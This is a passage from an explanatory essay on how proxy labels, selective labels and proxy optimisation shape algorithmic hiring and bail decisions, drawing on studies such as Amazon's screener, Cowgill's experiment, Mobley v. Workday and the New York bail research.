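| Hired | The interviewers' tastes, the number of vacancies, and whether the applicant accepted |
| Rated well by a manager | The manager's opinion of the person, and how easy the job was |
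| Promoted | Earlier ratings, vacancies higher up, and whether the firm feared losing the person |
| Still employed after a year | Other job offers, the journey to work, and how readily the firm dismisses people |

Staying in a job seems the most objective of these measures because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of a résumé, but its predictors can still be related to race. Evolv, whose software estimated how soon employees would leave, found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors. Barocas and Selbst report that Evolv removed distance from the model because it could be closely related to race in segregated cities. Removing distance, like deleting a postcode, left the label unchanged, and any other feature related to a long commute could still lower an applicant's score.

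Other objective measures also often cover only part of job performance, according to *Objective Criterion Measures* by Borman, Pulakos and Raghavan, which reviews eight common ones, including staff turnover, production rates and tests of job knowledge. In Neth's terms, these measures are subset proxies.

### Predicting the recruiter

If the label is a human decision, the model learns to predict what the person who made it would decide. Suppose recruiters invite 30% of applicants from one university to an interview, but only 15% of equally able applicants from another. A model trained on enough of these decisions will score applicants from the first university at 0.30 and those from the second at 0.15. These scores accurately forecast what the recruiters would do. If the firm then interviews only the highest scorers, applicants from the second university may get no interviews, although the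 recruiters used to invite some of them.

In the 1980s, a British medical school with far more applicants than places built a program to help select them. As Zuiderveen Borgesius recounts, the school trained the program on admission files from earlier years, which showed which applicants its staff had accepted. The program then discriminated against women and people from immigrant backgrounds. The *British Medical Journal* concluded that the program was reflecting a bias the school already had, rather than introducing a new one.

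Barocas and Selbst warned that the same could happen in hiring. If an employer had consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges, they said, a computer trained on those decisions might learn to reject them too. By the time they gave this warning, Amazon was having a similar problem with its own hiring software.

### Amazon's résumé screener

Nearly everything the public knows about this case comes from Dastin's Reuters article, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018). His sources were five anonymous people familiar with the project.

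In 2014, Amazon began building software to rate job applicants from one to five stars, with a team in Edinburgh that grew to about a dozen people. The team built 500 models for different jobs and locations and taught each to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The models learned from résumés that applicants, mostly men, had sent to Amazon over ten years.

By 2015 the company had realised that its ratings of candidates for software developer and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". They gave little weight to skills that most IT applicants listed, such as writing code in various languages. They favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, including "executed" and "captured".

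Amazon edited the models to make them neutral to the terms it had found, but Dastin's sources said this did not guarantee that the models wouldn't discriminate in other ways. The verbs show how easily that could happen. The models also often recommended unqualified people, with almost random results. Executives lost hope, and Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. Dastin's sources said recruiters had looked at the recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations.

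Amazon's models may have copied biased hiring decisions, as people often claim, but Dastin doesn't report what label they learned to predict. A shortage of women among the applicants isn't enough to explain the penalties. Suppose 800 men and 200 women apply and the firm hires 10% of each. A model trained to tell the 100 successful applicants from the other 900 would be unlikely to penalise the word "women's", because women did as well as men. The penalty would make sense if Amazon had hired a smaller share of its female applicants than of its male ones, or if the models favoured résumés that resembled those of existing staff. Men held most of the technical jobs at other large technology companies, and probably at Amazon too. Some of the odd weights may also have been noise, which is hard to avoid with 50,000 terms.

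Later accounts add little to Dastin's Reuters article. Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* cites it as its source and says Amazon abandoned the tool because of the risk of further discrimination. Dastin's sources also gave the tool's poor recommendations as a reason. Amazon declined to discuss the tool's problems with him, and no public data exist to check what it learned.

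### Are managers' ratings a better label?

An employer could try to avoid its recruiters' habits by training on managers' ratings of current employees. *"Potential" and the Gender Promotion Gap* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2022) studied such ratings for 29,809 management-track employees of a large North American retail chain. Each year, supervisors placed every employee in a "Nine Box" grid, with three levels for performance in the current job and three for future potential. Performance ratings often depended on results, such as whether a store manager's departments met their sales targets. Potential ratings were forecasts, and supervisors had little formal guidance on what potential meant.

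| Outcome | Women compared with men |
|---|---|
| Highest performance rating | 7.4% more likely |
| Lowest potential rating | 12% more likely |
| Highest potential rating | 28% less likely |
| Promotion | 13% less likely |
| Leaving the firm | Less likely |

Benson and colleagues studied managers, not software, but their results show how much a model could depend on its label. With records of the same workforce, women would look like the better candidates if the retailer trained a model on performance ratings or on who stayed, and men would if it used potential ratings or promotions.

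Differences in potential ratings accounted for up to half of the gender gap in promotions. This is hard to defend because the ratings underestimated women's future performance relative to men's. When Benson and colleagues compared men and women with the same performance and potential ratings, the women got higher performance ratings the following year. Even then, supervisors continued to rate the women's potential lower.

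Using one managerial rating to check another is difficult because supervisors might have been generous about women's performance. Benson and colleagues think this unlikely. Employees never saw the ratings, so supervisors could not have inflated them to raise morale, and a high performance rating helped women's chances of promotion about as much as men's. The strongest evidence is that women also did better than men in a group of sales workers whose actual sales were on file.

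Part of the gap seems to come from supervisors trying to keep men from leaving, rather than from a low opinion of women. Men were more likely to leave if the firm passed them over. Supervisors knew this and appear to have given higher potential ratings to people they were afraid of losing. The summary published with *Data and Code for "Potential" and the Gender Promotion Gap* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2025) names this strategic retention and stereotyping as the two mechanisms behind the gap. A model trained on potential ratings would therefore partly favour people who might quit, which is nearly the opposite of what most employers want from a new recruit.

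The potential ratings were still useful. Benson and colleagues calculated that if the firm ignored both potential and gender, the promotion gap would almost disappear, but the people promoted would perform worse on average. Raising the potential ratings of women with top performance ratings would remove the gap and improve the predicted performance of those promoted. In practice, supervisors might respond by marking women down further. But the calculation suggests that an employer with a biased label may do better to correct it than to discard it, if the employer has some independent evidence of the direction of the bias.

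### A model that did better than its teachers

Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, describes a field experiment in which a model trained on human decisions was better than the people who made them.

A large company trained a model on several hundred thousand past applications for software engineering jobs. The label was whether the company had made the applicant an offer. Applicants rejected by screeners on paper counted as failures, just like those who failed the interview, so the label combined the screeners' decisions with the interviewers'. The developers did not try to separate the two.

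The company then ran the model on about 40,000 new applications. The model estimated that roughly 800 applicants had at least a 10% chance of an offer. Half of them, chosen at random, went straight to an interview, and the others went through the usual human screening. Screeners and interviewers didn't know about the experiment. In the screened group, the screeners sent about half to interviews and rejected about 30%, and the rest withdrew. By comparing the two groups, Cowgill could estimate how applicants whom the screeners would have rejected performed.

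Compared with the candidates whom both the model and the screeners liked, they were 14% more likely to pass the interview and get an offer, and 18% more likely to accept it. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive (a standard deviation measures how much employees typically differ). They also included more women, members of racial minorities, graduates of less prestigious colleges, and people without a referral or previous experience.

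The gain in offers is less surprising, because the model had learned to predict offers. Productivity was not part of the label, so the gain there is better evidence that the model had found able people. Cowgill measured productivity partly by lines of code added and deleted. This is a crude proxy for good programming, but the company didn't reward staff for it and so gave them no reason to pad their code. The experiment covered one job at one location.

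### Why inconsistent recruiters help

The screeners' inconsistency helps to explain how the model could improve on them. Suppose a screener's opinion of an applicant with features $x$ is

$$a(x)+b(x)+\varepsilon$$

where $a(x)$ is the applicant's likely ability, $b(x)$ is a bias that all the screeners share, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever differs from one screener or one day to the next, such as mood or a personal dislike of a certain font. A model fitted to thousands of these opinions averages $\varepsilon$ away and learns $a(x)+b(x)$. It keeps the prejudice but applies it consistently, and if the screeners were erratic enough, this alone makes its choices better than theirs.

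In Cowgill's own theory, the model can also overcome some of the shared bias. For example, a screener might repeatedly choose between a conventional candidate, who has a 20% chance of passing the interview, and an unconventional one, who has a 60% chance. The screener prefers conventional candidates but is inconsistent, and picks the unconventional one with probability $q$. Anyone who isn't interviewed gets no offer. The share of unconventional candidates with an offer is $0.6q$, and the share of conventional ones is $0.2(1-q)$. The model always picks the kind with the higher share.

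| How often screeners pick the unconventional candidate | Unconventional candidates with offers | Conventional candidates with offers | Screeners' picks who pass | Model's picks who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 18% | 14% | 32% | 60% |
| 20% | 12% | 16% | 28% | 20% |
| Never | 0% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The model's effect reverses when $q$ is 25%. It nearly doubles the screeners' success rate if they pick unconventional candidates slightly more often than that, but lowers it if they pick them slightly less often, because the model removes the lucky mistakes that used to get some of the better candidates through. If the screeners never pick unconventional candidates, the model copies them, since the files contain no unconventional candidate with an offer.

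A hiring model matches past decisions most closely when the people who made them were consistent, which is also when it can improve on them least. An employer that chooses a tool because it closely matches its recruiters' choices may be choosing the one that copies their prejudices most closely.

The theory also depends on how interviewers judge candidates. If they are so biased against unconventional candidates that fewer than 20% of them pass, the model won't learn to prefer those candidates, however inconsistent the screeners are. In Cowgill's terms, noise in who gets selected can't correct a sufficiently strong bias in how people are judged afterwards. The retailer's potential ratings look like such a bias, since supervisors kept underrating women even after seeing how they performed.

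Cowgill also warns against judging a model by its weights alone. A model may mark down applicants without experience and still help them, if recruiters used to mark them down more. Dastin's sources described how Amazon's models treated women's résumés, but not how its recruiters had treated them, so the penalties don't show that women would have done worse with the software than without it.

### Language models and AI interviewers

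An employer can now ask a general-purpose language model to rank résumés against a job description without anyone at the firm choosing a label, the outcome a model is trained to predict. The model was trained on a very large body of text and, if it is a chatbot, trained further on what makes a good answer. Its rankings reflect that training and the wording of the request, so the employer can't look up which past decisions it is copying.

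Researchers mostly audit these systems by changing only the name on a résumé. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three models that score how closely a résumé matches a job description, using more than 500 résumés and 500 job descriptions from nine occupations. The models favoured names associated with White people in 85% of the tests and names associated with Black people in 9%. They favoured men's names in 52% and women's in 11%.

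*Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reported a different result for gender. Five chatbot models scored about 361,000 invented résumés. Women got higher scores than men with similar qualifications, while Black men got lower ones. These small differences could change a candidate's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points. Developers have since replaced the models used in both audits, and because the audits disagree about gender, it isn't safe to assume that newer models favour men or women. A test that changes only names also can't show whether the top-ranked candidates would be good at the job.

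Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested AI interviews at a recruitment firm hiring customer service staff in the Philippines. They randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. With AI interviews, 12% more applicants got an offer, 18% more started work, and 17% more were still in the job after 30 days.

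These percentages are shares of all applicants, so retention rose almost entirely because more of them started the job. Those who started were about as likely to last a month whichever kind of interview they had. The firm therefore filled more posts with no sign of hiring worse people, at least over a month. The AI improved the features by gathering information, apparently more of what recruiters needed than human interviewers did, but recruiters still judged merit.

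### Mobley v. Workday

The main legal test of hiring software in the United States is a 2023 lawsuit against Workday, whose human resources, payroll and purchasing software is in use at more than 11,500 organisations. The plaintiff, Derek Mobley, is a Black man over 40 with disabilities. According to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026), he says employers using Workday's tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs, in several cases within hours.

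Mobley and the applicants who have joined him allege discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. They rely on the theory of disparate impact, which covers practices that disproportionately harm a protected group, even if nobody intended it. In 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination. The case concerns three features. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch searches for past applicants who might suit a new vacancy.

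Workday denies the allegations. A spokesperson told ITPro, in *'The claims in the suit are false'*, that its tools don't make hiring decisions and that they look "only at job qualifications, not protected traits". Software that ignores protected traits can still have a disparate impact, because qualifications, like postcodes, can be related to those traits. In their argument about disability, the plaintiffs allege that the software uses gaps in employment, which people with illnesses are more likely to have.

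Most of the rulings in 2026 were about procedure. On 1 June, Lin ruled that Workday did not have to hand over its bias-testing data because attorney-client privilege protected it, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Three weeks later she let claims under California law go ahead, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs, develops and operates its screening tools from its headquarters there. She also let the claim about employment gaps proceed. In July she refused to let the company appeal early against her ruling that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law.

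The dispute is now about whether applicants can sue as a group. In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed people over 40 to join a collective age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked her to certify much larger classes for the other claims. On 10 November Workday opposed that request and asked her to break up the over-40s group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the 15,000 people, and that each employer configures the software and decides whom to reject. Workday also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the parties exchanged don't include it.

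Workday also notes that applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had turned on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence either way, because most applications fail at any employer. A useful comparison would need the rejection rates for older and younger applicants at both sets of employers. The argument that employers make the decisions is stronger, but it depends on how much the software influences recruiters. In Cowgill's experiment, screeners who learned the model's assessment deferred to it.

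No court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone. Workday's training label for each feature, if there was one, is not publicly known. The plaintiffs contend that the tools rely on historical hiring data, according to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast from the law firm Duane Morris. Workday says that two different companies built the three features and trained them on different data. These statements could both be true, but they don't identify a label. A feature that compares a résumé with a job posting might not need any record of past hires, and so be more like the language models than like Amazon's screener. Lin will hear both of Workday's arguments about group claims on 9 March 2027.

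## When outcomes are recorded only for the people selected

An employer that doesn't want a model to copy its recruiters' decisions can train it on employees' job performance instead. But the employer has performance records only for the people it hired, so it will never learn how the applicants it rejected would have done. Courts have the same problem with bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody finds out whether that person would have come back to court or committed a crime in the meantime.

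Outcomes recorded only for the people selected by a past decision are called *selective labels*. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) quotes a 2017 article by Lakkaraju and colleagues, which describes such outcomes as "themselves a consequence of the existing choices of the human decision-makers". The missing outcomes cause problems even if every recorded outcome is accurate. The invented examples below assume that every recorded label matches the target, to keep this problem separate from label bias.

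### What a model learns from the people selected

Write $S=1$ if someone was selected (hired, or released) and $S=0$ if not. The outcome $Y$ is on file only when $S=1$, so a model trained on the file learns $P(Y=1\mid x,S=1)$. The designer wants the chance for anyone with features $x$:

$$P(Y=1\mid x)=P(S=1\mid x)\,P(Y=1\mid x,S=1)+P(S=0\mid x)\,P(Y=1\mid x,S=0)$$

No file contains the last factor, the success rate of the people who were turned away. This matters because selectors usually know more than $x$, so the people they rejected may differ from the people they chose with the same $x$. If selectors knew only $x$, the two groups would be alike and the missing rate would hardly matter.

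Suppose an interviewer talks to 200 applicants with identical files. Half interview well, and 80% of those would do well in the job. The other half interview badly, and 30% of those would do well. The firm hires 90 of those who interviewed well and 10 of those who interviewed badly, but keeps no record of the interviews.

| | People | Share who would do well | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
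| Hired | 100 | 75% | 75% |
| Rejected | 100 | 35% | 75% |
| All applicants | 200 | 55% | 75% |

The model's prediction is accurate for the people the firm hired, and a test on hires left out of the training data would confirm this. For the rejected applicants, its prediction is more than double the true figure. In bail decisions, by contrast, judges try to release the safer defendants, so a model trained on the people they released will tend to underestimate the risk from the people they detained.

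The harm depends on how the firm uses the model. If the model only picks people to interview, and the interviewer then chooses as before, 75% is still a good forecast for those who get the job. If the firm drops the interview and hires on the score, only 55% of its new employees will do well.

### How a biased manager can raise a group's scores

Rambachan and Roth showed in *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2020) that, with selective labels, a model trained on biased decisions can reverse the bias rather than reproduce it.

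In the hiring version of their model, a manager correctly estimates each applicant's chance of doing well from the recorded features $X$ and from unrecorded information $U$, such as an interview. $R=1$ marks the group that the manager is biased against. The manager hires an applicant if

$$P(Y=1\mid X,U,R)\ \ge\ c+\tau R$$

where $c$ is the bar for everyone else and $\tau$ is the extra amount that the manager demands from this group. Economists call this taste-based discrimination. The manager has no false beliefs about the applicants but holds some of them to a higher standard.

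For example, suppose a manager is hiring from two equally able groups, A and B, each with 100 applicants whose files all look the same. In each group, 50 people have a 40% chance of doing well, 30 have a 60% chance and 20 have an 80% chance, and the manager can tell which chance each person has. The manager hires people from group A if their chance is at least 50%, but requires at least 70% from group B.

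| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants who would do well | 54% | 54% |
| Applicants hired | 50 | 20 |
| Score if the label is the performance of those hired | 68% | 80% |
| Score if the label is the hiring decision | 50% | 20% |
| Score if rejected applicants count as failures | 34% | 16% |

The manager took only the best people from group B, so the employees from that group perform better on average. A model trained on their performance will score applicants from group B higher, although the two groups are equally able. If the manager had used the same bar for both groups, the model would have given both 68%. Raising a bar can't lower the average of the people who clear it, so as the manager's bias against group B increases, the group's scores rise or stay the same. Rambachan and Roth call this *bias reversal*.

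A model trained to predict the manager's decisions inherits the bias, because the higher bar for group B means fewer hires from that group. A model also inherits the bias if its designers keep all the applicants in the data and label the rejected ones as failures. In both cases the bias changes the labels, whereas in bias reversal it changes only who is in the data.

The screening model in Cowgill's experiment learned from a label of this kind, yet it picked more women and members of racial minorities than the screeners did. This is consistent with Rambachan and Roth, who proved that more bias against a group lowers the group's scores, but not that the model must end up as biased as the people it learned from.

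Bias reversal also happens when prejudice leads to more selection instead of less. Police officers who are biased against Black pedestrians search them on weaker suspicion, so those searches turn up contraband less often. A model trained on the results rates Black pedestrians as less likely to be carrying it. If the officers searched every Black pedestrian they stopped, the model would learn the true rate for Black pedestrians but still overestimate the rate for White pedestrians.

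Rambachan and Roth illustrated this with data from New York's stop-and-frisk programme, which recorded more than 350,000 searches between 2008 and 2013. They kept only stops that had led to a search, so that they knew what the officer had found, and then treated half of these searches as if they had not happened. To simulate different amounts of bias, they varied the share of the remaining searches that were of Black people from 80% to 95%. They also withheld the officer's stated reason for the stop from the model, so that this reason could serve as $U$. As the simulated bias grew, a model trained on what officers found placed fewer Black people in the riskier half of its predictions, while a model trained on whom officers searched placed more there.

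The result shows that the theorem works with realistic data. It can't show that New York's real search records produce bias reversal, because the researchers made the simulated officers follow the theorem's decision rule.

Real managers may not follow that rule. Suppose the manager in the example pays so little attention to group B's interviews that the 20 people hired are effectively chosen at random. Then 54% of them will do well, compared with 68% of the hires from group A, and the model will favour group A. Rambachan and Roth allow for some random error in the manager's estimates, but they acknowledge that stereotypes, or judgements that are less accurate for one group, could lead to other conclusions. Their result also requires an unbiased measure of performance, which the retailer's ratings of employees' potential would not provide because they underrated women.

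Their main theorem also assumes that the model takes each person's group as an input, which may be illegal. If the other features predict group membership almost perfectly, removing it changes little. If they predict it only partly, some of the change in scores goes to people in the other group with similar features, and the gap between the groups can move in either direction.

### Comparing lenient and strict judges

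Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, explain why a detained defendant's missing outcome can't be reliably inferred from similar defendants who were released. Two defendants may look identical in the data even though the judge had a good reason to release one and detain the other. Designers still have to handle these cases, and Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, tried five ways of doing so with court data from Pennsylvania.

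A more cautious researcher can calculate a range. If judges release 70% of the defendants with a certain file, and 20% of those released fail to appear in court, then 14% of all such defendants are known failures. The 30% in jail could have added 0 to 30 percentage points if released, so the true rate is between 14% and 44%. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives ranges for comparing algorithms with human decision-makers. It gets a single answer only by assuming that people with the same recorded features were selected for reasons unrelated to their outcomes, and that everyone had some chance of selection.

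Cowgill's company avoided the problem by sending randomly chosen applicants straight to an interview. Courts can't release defendants at random, but they often assign them to judges almost at random, and some judges are much more lenient than others.

Suppose lenient and strict judges each see 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judges release 900, of whom 180 fail to appear in court. The strict judges release 800, of whom 144 fail to appear, so detaining 100 more people prevents 36 failures. A researcher can use an algorithm to pick the 100 riskiest of the 900 people whom the lenient judges released. Because all 900 went free, court records show how many of those 100 failed to appear. If 60 did, the algorithm would have prevented 60 failures by detaining the same number of additional people as the strict judges.

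This method doesn't need the outcome of anyone in jail, so it can test only whether an algorithm is good at choosing additional people to detain. It can't show what would happen if a court released people whom even lenient judges keep in jail. It also assumes that lenient and strict judges are equally good at using what they see in the courtroom. If the lenient judges chose their own 100 detainees unusually well, the method would wrongly attribute the results of their skill to the algorithm.

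### The New York bail study

Ludwig and Mullainathan used this method in a 2018 study with Jon Kleinberg and others. They had data on 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The most lenient fifth of judges had a release rate nearly 25 percentage points higher than the strictest fifth. The algorithm used only information judges had at the bail hearing, such as the current charge and earlier convictions, and did not use race, ethnicity or sex.

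Kleinberg and colleagues found that stricter judges could have prevented the same number of failures while detaining about half as many extra people, or prevented about three quarters more failures while detaining the same number of people.

The study's best-known figures come from a broader simulation, in which the court follows the algorithm's ranking for every defendant. "Crime" would fall by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the number in jail would fall by up to 41.9% with the same amount of crime. These estimates are less secure than the comparison between judges, because the algorithm would release some people whom judges had detained. The researchers had to estimate those people's outcomes from similar defendants who went free, the step Ludwig and Mullainathan warn about. The algorithm still did better than the judges under more pessimistic assumptions about the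 detained defendants.

The word "crime" is misleading here because these figures measure missed court dates. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court, so the researchers trained the algorithm on failure to appear and used "crime" as a convenient name for any bad outcome. Courts know who failed to appear, so the main result is largely free of label bias.

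The algorithm also did better than judges on rearrest, including for violent crime. But part of its advantage may come from predicting where police make arrests. A judge who rightly detained someone likely to commit crimes that police would never solve gets no credit on this measure. The study shows that the algorithm could reduce recorded rearrests, but not how much of that reduction would reflect less crime. Judges may also have had goals other than preventing either outcome.

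Other researchers have used New York's bail decisions to study the judges. According to Courthouse News' *can algorithms help judges make decisions*, Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of the city's judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (2022), Arnold, Dobbie and Hull used differences between judges to estimate the average risk of misconduct among all Black and all White defendants, including those in jail. The more defendants a judge releases, the closer their misconduct rate comes to the rate for all defendants, so the researchers could extrapolate to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone. They concluded that about two thirds of the racial gap in release rates arose between defendants of equal risk. Their measure of misconduct includes rearrest, so the estimate depends partly on whom police arrest.

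In November 2019 New York City introduced a bail tool based on a model of this kind, which Ludwig and Mullainathan's research centre had helped to build. The city set the cut-off for recommending release by estimating how many more people judges could release without raising the failure-to-appear rate. The previous tool had recommended release for 32% of Black defendants and 41% of White defendants, while the new one recommended it for about 84% of each group. Judges still made the decisions, and the actual release rate was three percentage points higher for White defendants.

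### Choosing people in order to learn about them

Comparing judges works only for kinds of people whom somebody has released or hired. If a firm never interviews applicants from a certain background, no method can recover how they would have done. Once a model does the choosing, retraining it on new data may not help. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a minimal example. A lender, say, scores people as $\theta x$ and accepts anyone whose score is at least zero. Whenever $\theta$ is positive, it accepts only people with $x=1$, all of whom repay. Every retraining therefore favours a larger $\theta$, up to the maximum the designer allows, and the lender gets no data that could correct its view of the people it rejects.

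Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020), in *Hiring as Exploration*, studied a way to avoid this problem by interviewing some applicants partly because the firm knows little about people like them. They used data from a US Fortune 500 company hiring for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company received 88,666 applications between January 2016 and April 2019. Human screeners rejected about 95% of them on the résumé alone, and about one interview in ten led to a hire.

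The researchers compared the screeners with two models, both of which started from the records of 2,617 people whom the company had interviewed before 2018. A standard model picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired if interviewed. The exploring model added a bonus for uncertainty:

$$\text{score}(x)=\hat P(Y=1\mid x)+\alpha\sqrt{(x-\bar x)^{\top}V^{-1}(x-\bar x)}$$

Here $\bar x$ is the average applicant, and $V$ adds up how much the people in the training data vary on each feature. The bonus is large for applicants who differ from the average in ways that are rare in the training data. Li and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1.96, so each applicant's score is roughly the top of a 95% confidence interval, in effect the most optimistic estimate that the data allow.

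A simplified case with one feature shows how the bonus changes. If 50 of 1,000 past interviewees went to a community college, the formula gives the next such applicant a bonus of 0.27 and everyone else about 0.01. After 150 more interviews with community college applicants, the bonus for that group falls to 0.13. If those 150 turn out to be weak candidates, the group's predicted chance of being hired also falls, and the model stops choosing applicants from it.

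Li and colleagues ran both models on the 39,947 applications from 2018 and 2019, retraining them after every 100 applicants. Each model selected as many people as the screeners had.

| | Human screeners | Standard model | Exploring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of those selected | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Estimated share hired after interview | 10% | 32% | 27% |

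Both models chose candidates with a far better chance of being hired than the screeners' picks. Compared with the screeners, the standard model more than halved the share who were Black or Hispanic, while the exploring model more than doubled it. The researchers had not programmed the exploring model to seek diversity. Black and Hispanic applicants received only slightly larger bonuses on average, but the firm interviews so few people that a small advantage near the top of the ranking can change who is selected. When the researchers removed race, ethnicity and gender from the exploring model's data, the Black and Hispanic share of its picks fell to 14%, which was still above the screeners' share.

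The hiring rates in the last row are estimates, because the company never interviewed most of the people the models selected. Li and colleagues inferred those people's results from interviewed applicants with similar features. The same method fails for bail, but it is more defensible here because the screeners never met the applicants and saw little beyond what was in the data. They did see the name of an applicant's university, while the models were given only its rank.

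Differences between screeners provide a check. The company assigned applicants to screeners at random, and a fairly lenient screener (at the 75th percentile) passed 50% more applicants than a fairly strict one (at the 25th). Strict screeners were more selective, but the applicants they passed did no better in interviews, which suggests that screeners were not good at spotting hidden talent. Among applicants who got an interview only because they had drawn a lenient screener, those with high scores from either model were more likely to be hired. These high scorers were also more likely to be Black or Hispanic if the score came from the exploring model, and less likely if it came from the standard one.

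The simulation could not fully test the value of exploring. When the exploring model selected someone the company had not interviewed, there was no result to add to its data, so it learned nothing. In real use, it would have learned faster. The company would also have interviewed some weaker candidates, which may be why the exploring model's estimated hiring rate was a little lower than the standard model's.

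Being hired is a proxy for being good at the job, since it also depends on the interviewers' tastes and on whether the candidate accepts. Training the model on offers instead of hires gave similar results, but this removes only the effect of the candidate's decision. If the interviewers hold one group to a higher standard, both models will reproduce that bias, just as a model trained on the biased manager's decisions would. Li and colleagues accept this, and describe their result as an improvement by the firm's standards.

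They also looked at job performance, but only 296 of the nearly 49,000 people in the training data had performance ratings, too few to train a model on. Among employees with some record of performance, those the screeners would have favoured were, if anything, less likely to get top ratings or promotions, while the models' scores mostly had a weak positive relationship with both. This is mildly reassuring about the models, but all of these employees had already got past the screeners and interviewers, so the check also has a selective labels problem.

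## What happens as the proxy is optimised harder

A company that hires the 10 highest scorers out of 10,000 applicants relies on its score much more heavily than one that hires the top 1,000. If the score measured ability perfectly, a stricter cutoff would always bring in better people. With a proxy, the result depends on why the proxy differs from the target. An inaccurate score does much less damage if people can't raise it by neglecting other work or by changing what they write down.

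### Choosing from the top of a ranking

Suppose applicants' test scores and job ability are both normally distributed (bell-shaped), with a correlation of 0.5. If both are measured in standard deviations above the average applicant, someone who scores $p$ has an expected ability of $0.5\,p$, because a high score reflects luck and irrelevant skills as well as ability.

| Applicants hired | Average score | Average ability |
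|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 0.88 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 1.33 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.37 | 1.68 |

An employer that expects ability to match scores will be more disappointed as it becomes stricter, because the shortfall grows from about 0.9 to 1.7. But stricter selection still brings in more able people, so this isn't *proxy failure*, in which raising the proxy further lowers the target. Manheim and Garrabrant list this growing shortfall as the "regressional" variant of Goodhart's law, and it is the mildest one.

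The employer may even wrongly conclude that its test barely predicts performance, because it can check the test only against the performance of the people it hired. Those hires are the top 10% of scorers, and their scores are so similar that the correlation between score and ability is only about 0.23.

That favourable result depends on errors following a normal distribution, in which very large errors are extremely rare. Suppose the software misreads ten of the 10,000 files and gives top marks to ten applicants of average ability. If the company hires 1,000 people, their average ability is 0.87, so the mistake hardly matters. If it hires 100, the average rises to 1.22. If it hires ten, it hires only the misread applicants, and the average falls to zero. Selection alone can therefore cause proxy failure when the biggest errors are larger than the biggest real differences between people.

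### When raising the proxy uses up something else

Choosing an applicant doesn't change anyone's ability, but raising a proxy often takes time or money that could have gone elsewhere. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this situation mathematically.

In their model, $L$ attributes describe the state of the world, $s$. People want more of each attribute, so the true value, $U(s)$, rises with every one. Resources are limited, so only states with $C(s)\le 0$ are possible, where the cost $C$ also rises with every attribute. Each attribute $i$ has a lowest possible level, $b_i$. A designer gives a machine a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and the machine keeps changing the world to raise that proxy.

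Their first theorem is that if this process converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible level. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the process would not have finished.

One of their examples is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention. The highest possible true value is 20, with each attribute at 5. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The proxy includes only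 revenue and engagement quality. In the simulation, true value rose at first, levelled off and then fell. If diversity and well-being can't go below zero, optimising the proxy leads to a true value of about 14.

The second theorem gives a condition under which such losses have no limit. For every level $u$, the set of affordable states worth at least $u$,

$$\{s: C(s)\le 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s)\ge u\},$$

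must be compact, which here means closed and bounded. (This set ignores the minimum levels $b_i$.) Roughly, an endless loss of one attribute must eventually drag value below any given level, however well the machine spends the savings. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this condition holds if and only if optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes value below any level you name, provided that a missing attribute can fall far enough.

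### Worse than the best, or worse than before?

Neth thinks that the proviso carries too much of the weight, and shows why with two attributes, $x$ and $y$. True value is $x+y$, neither attribute can be negative, and resources limit them to

$$2^x+2^y\le 20.$$

The total value is highest, at about 6.64, when $x$ and $y$ are both about 3.32. If the proxy is $x$ alone, optimisation ends with $y=0$ and $2^x=19$, so $x$ and the total value are both about 4.25.

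Whether this is a loss depends on the starting point. The table shows a machine that uses up any spare resources before cutting $y$.

| Stage | Value, starting from (3, 3) | Value, starting from (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 4 |
| $x$ as high as possible without cutting $y$ | 6.58 | 6 |
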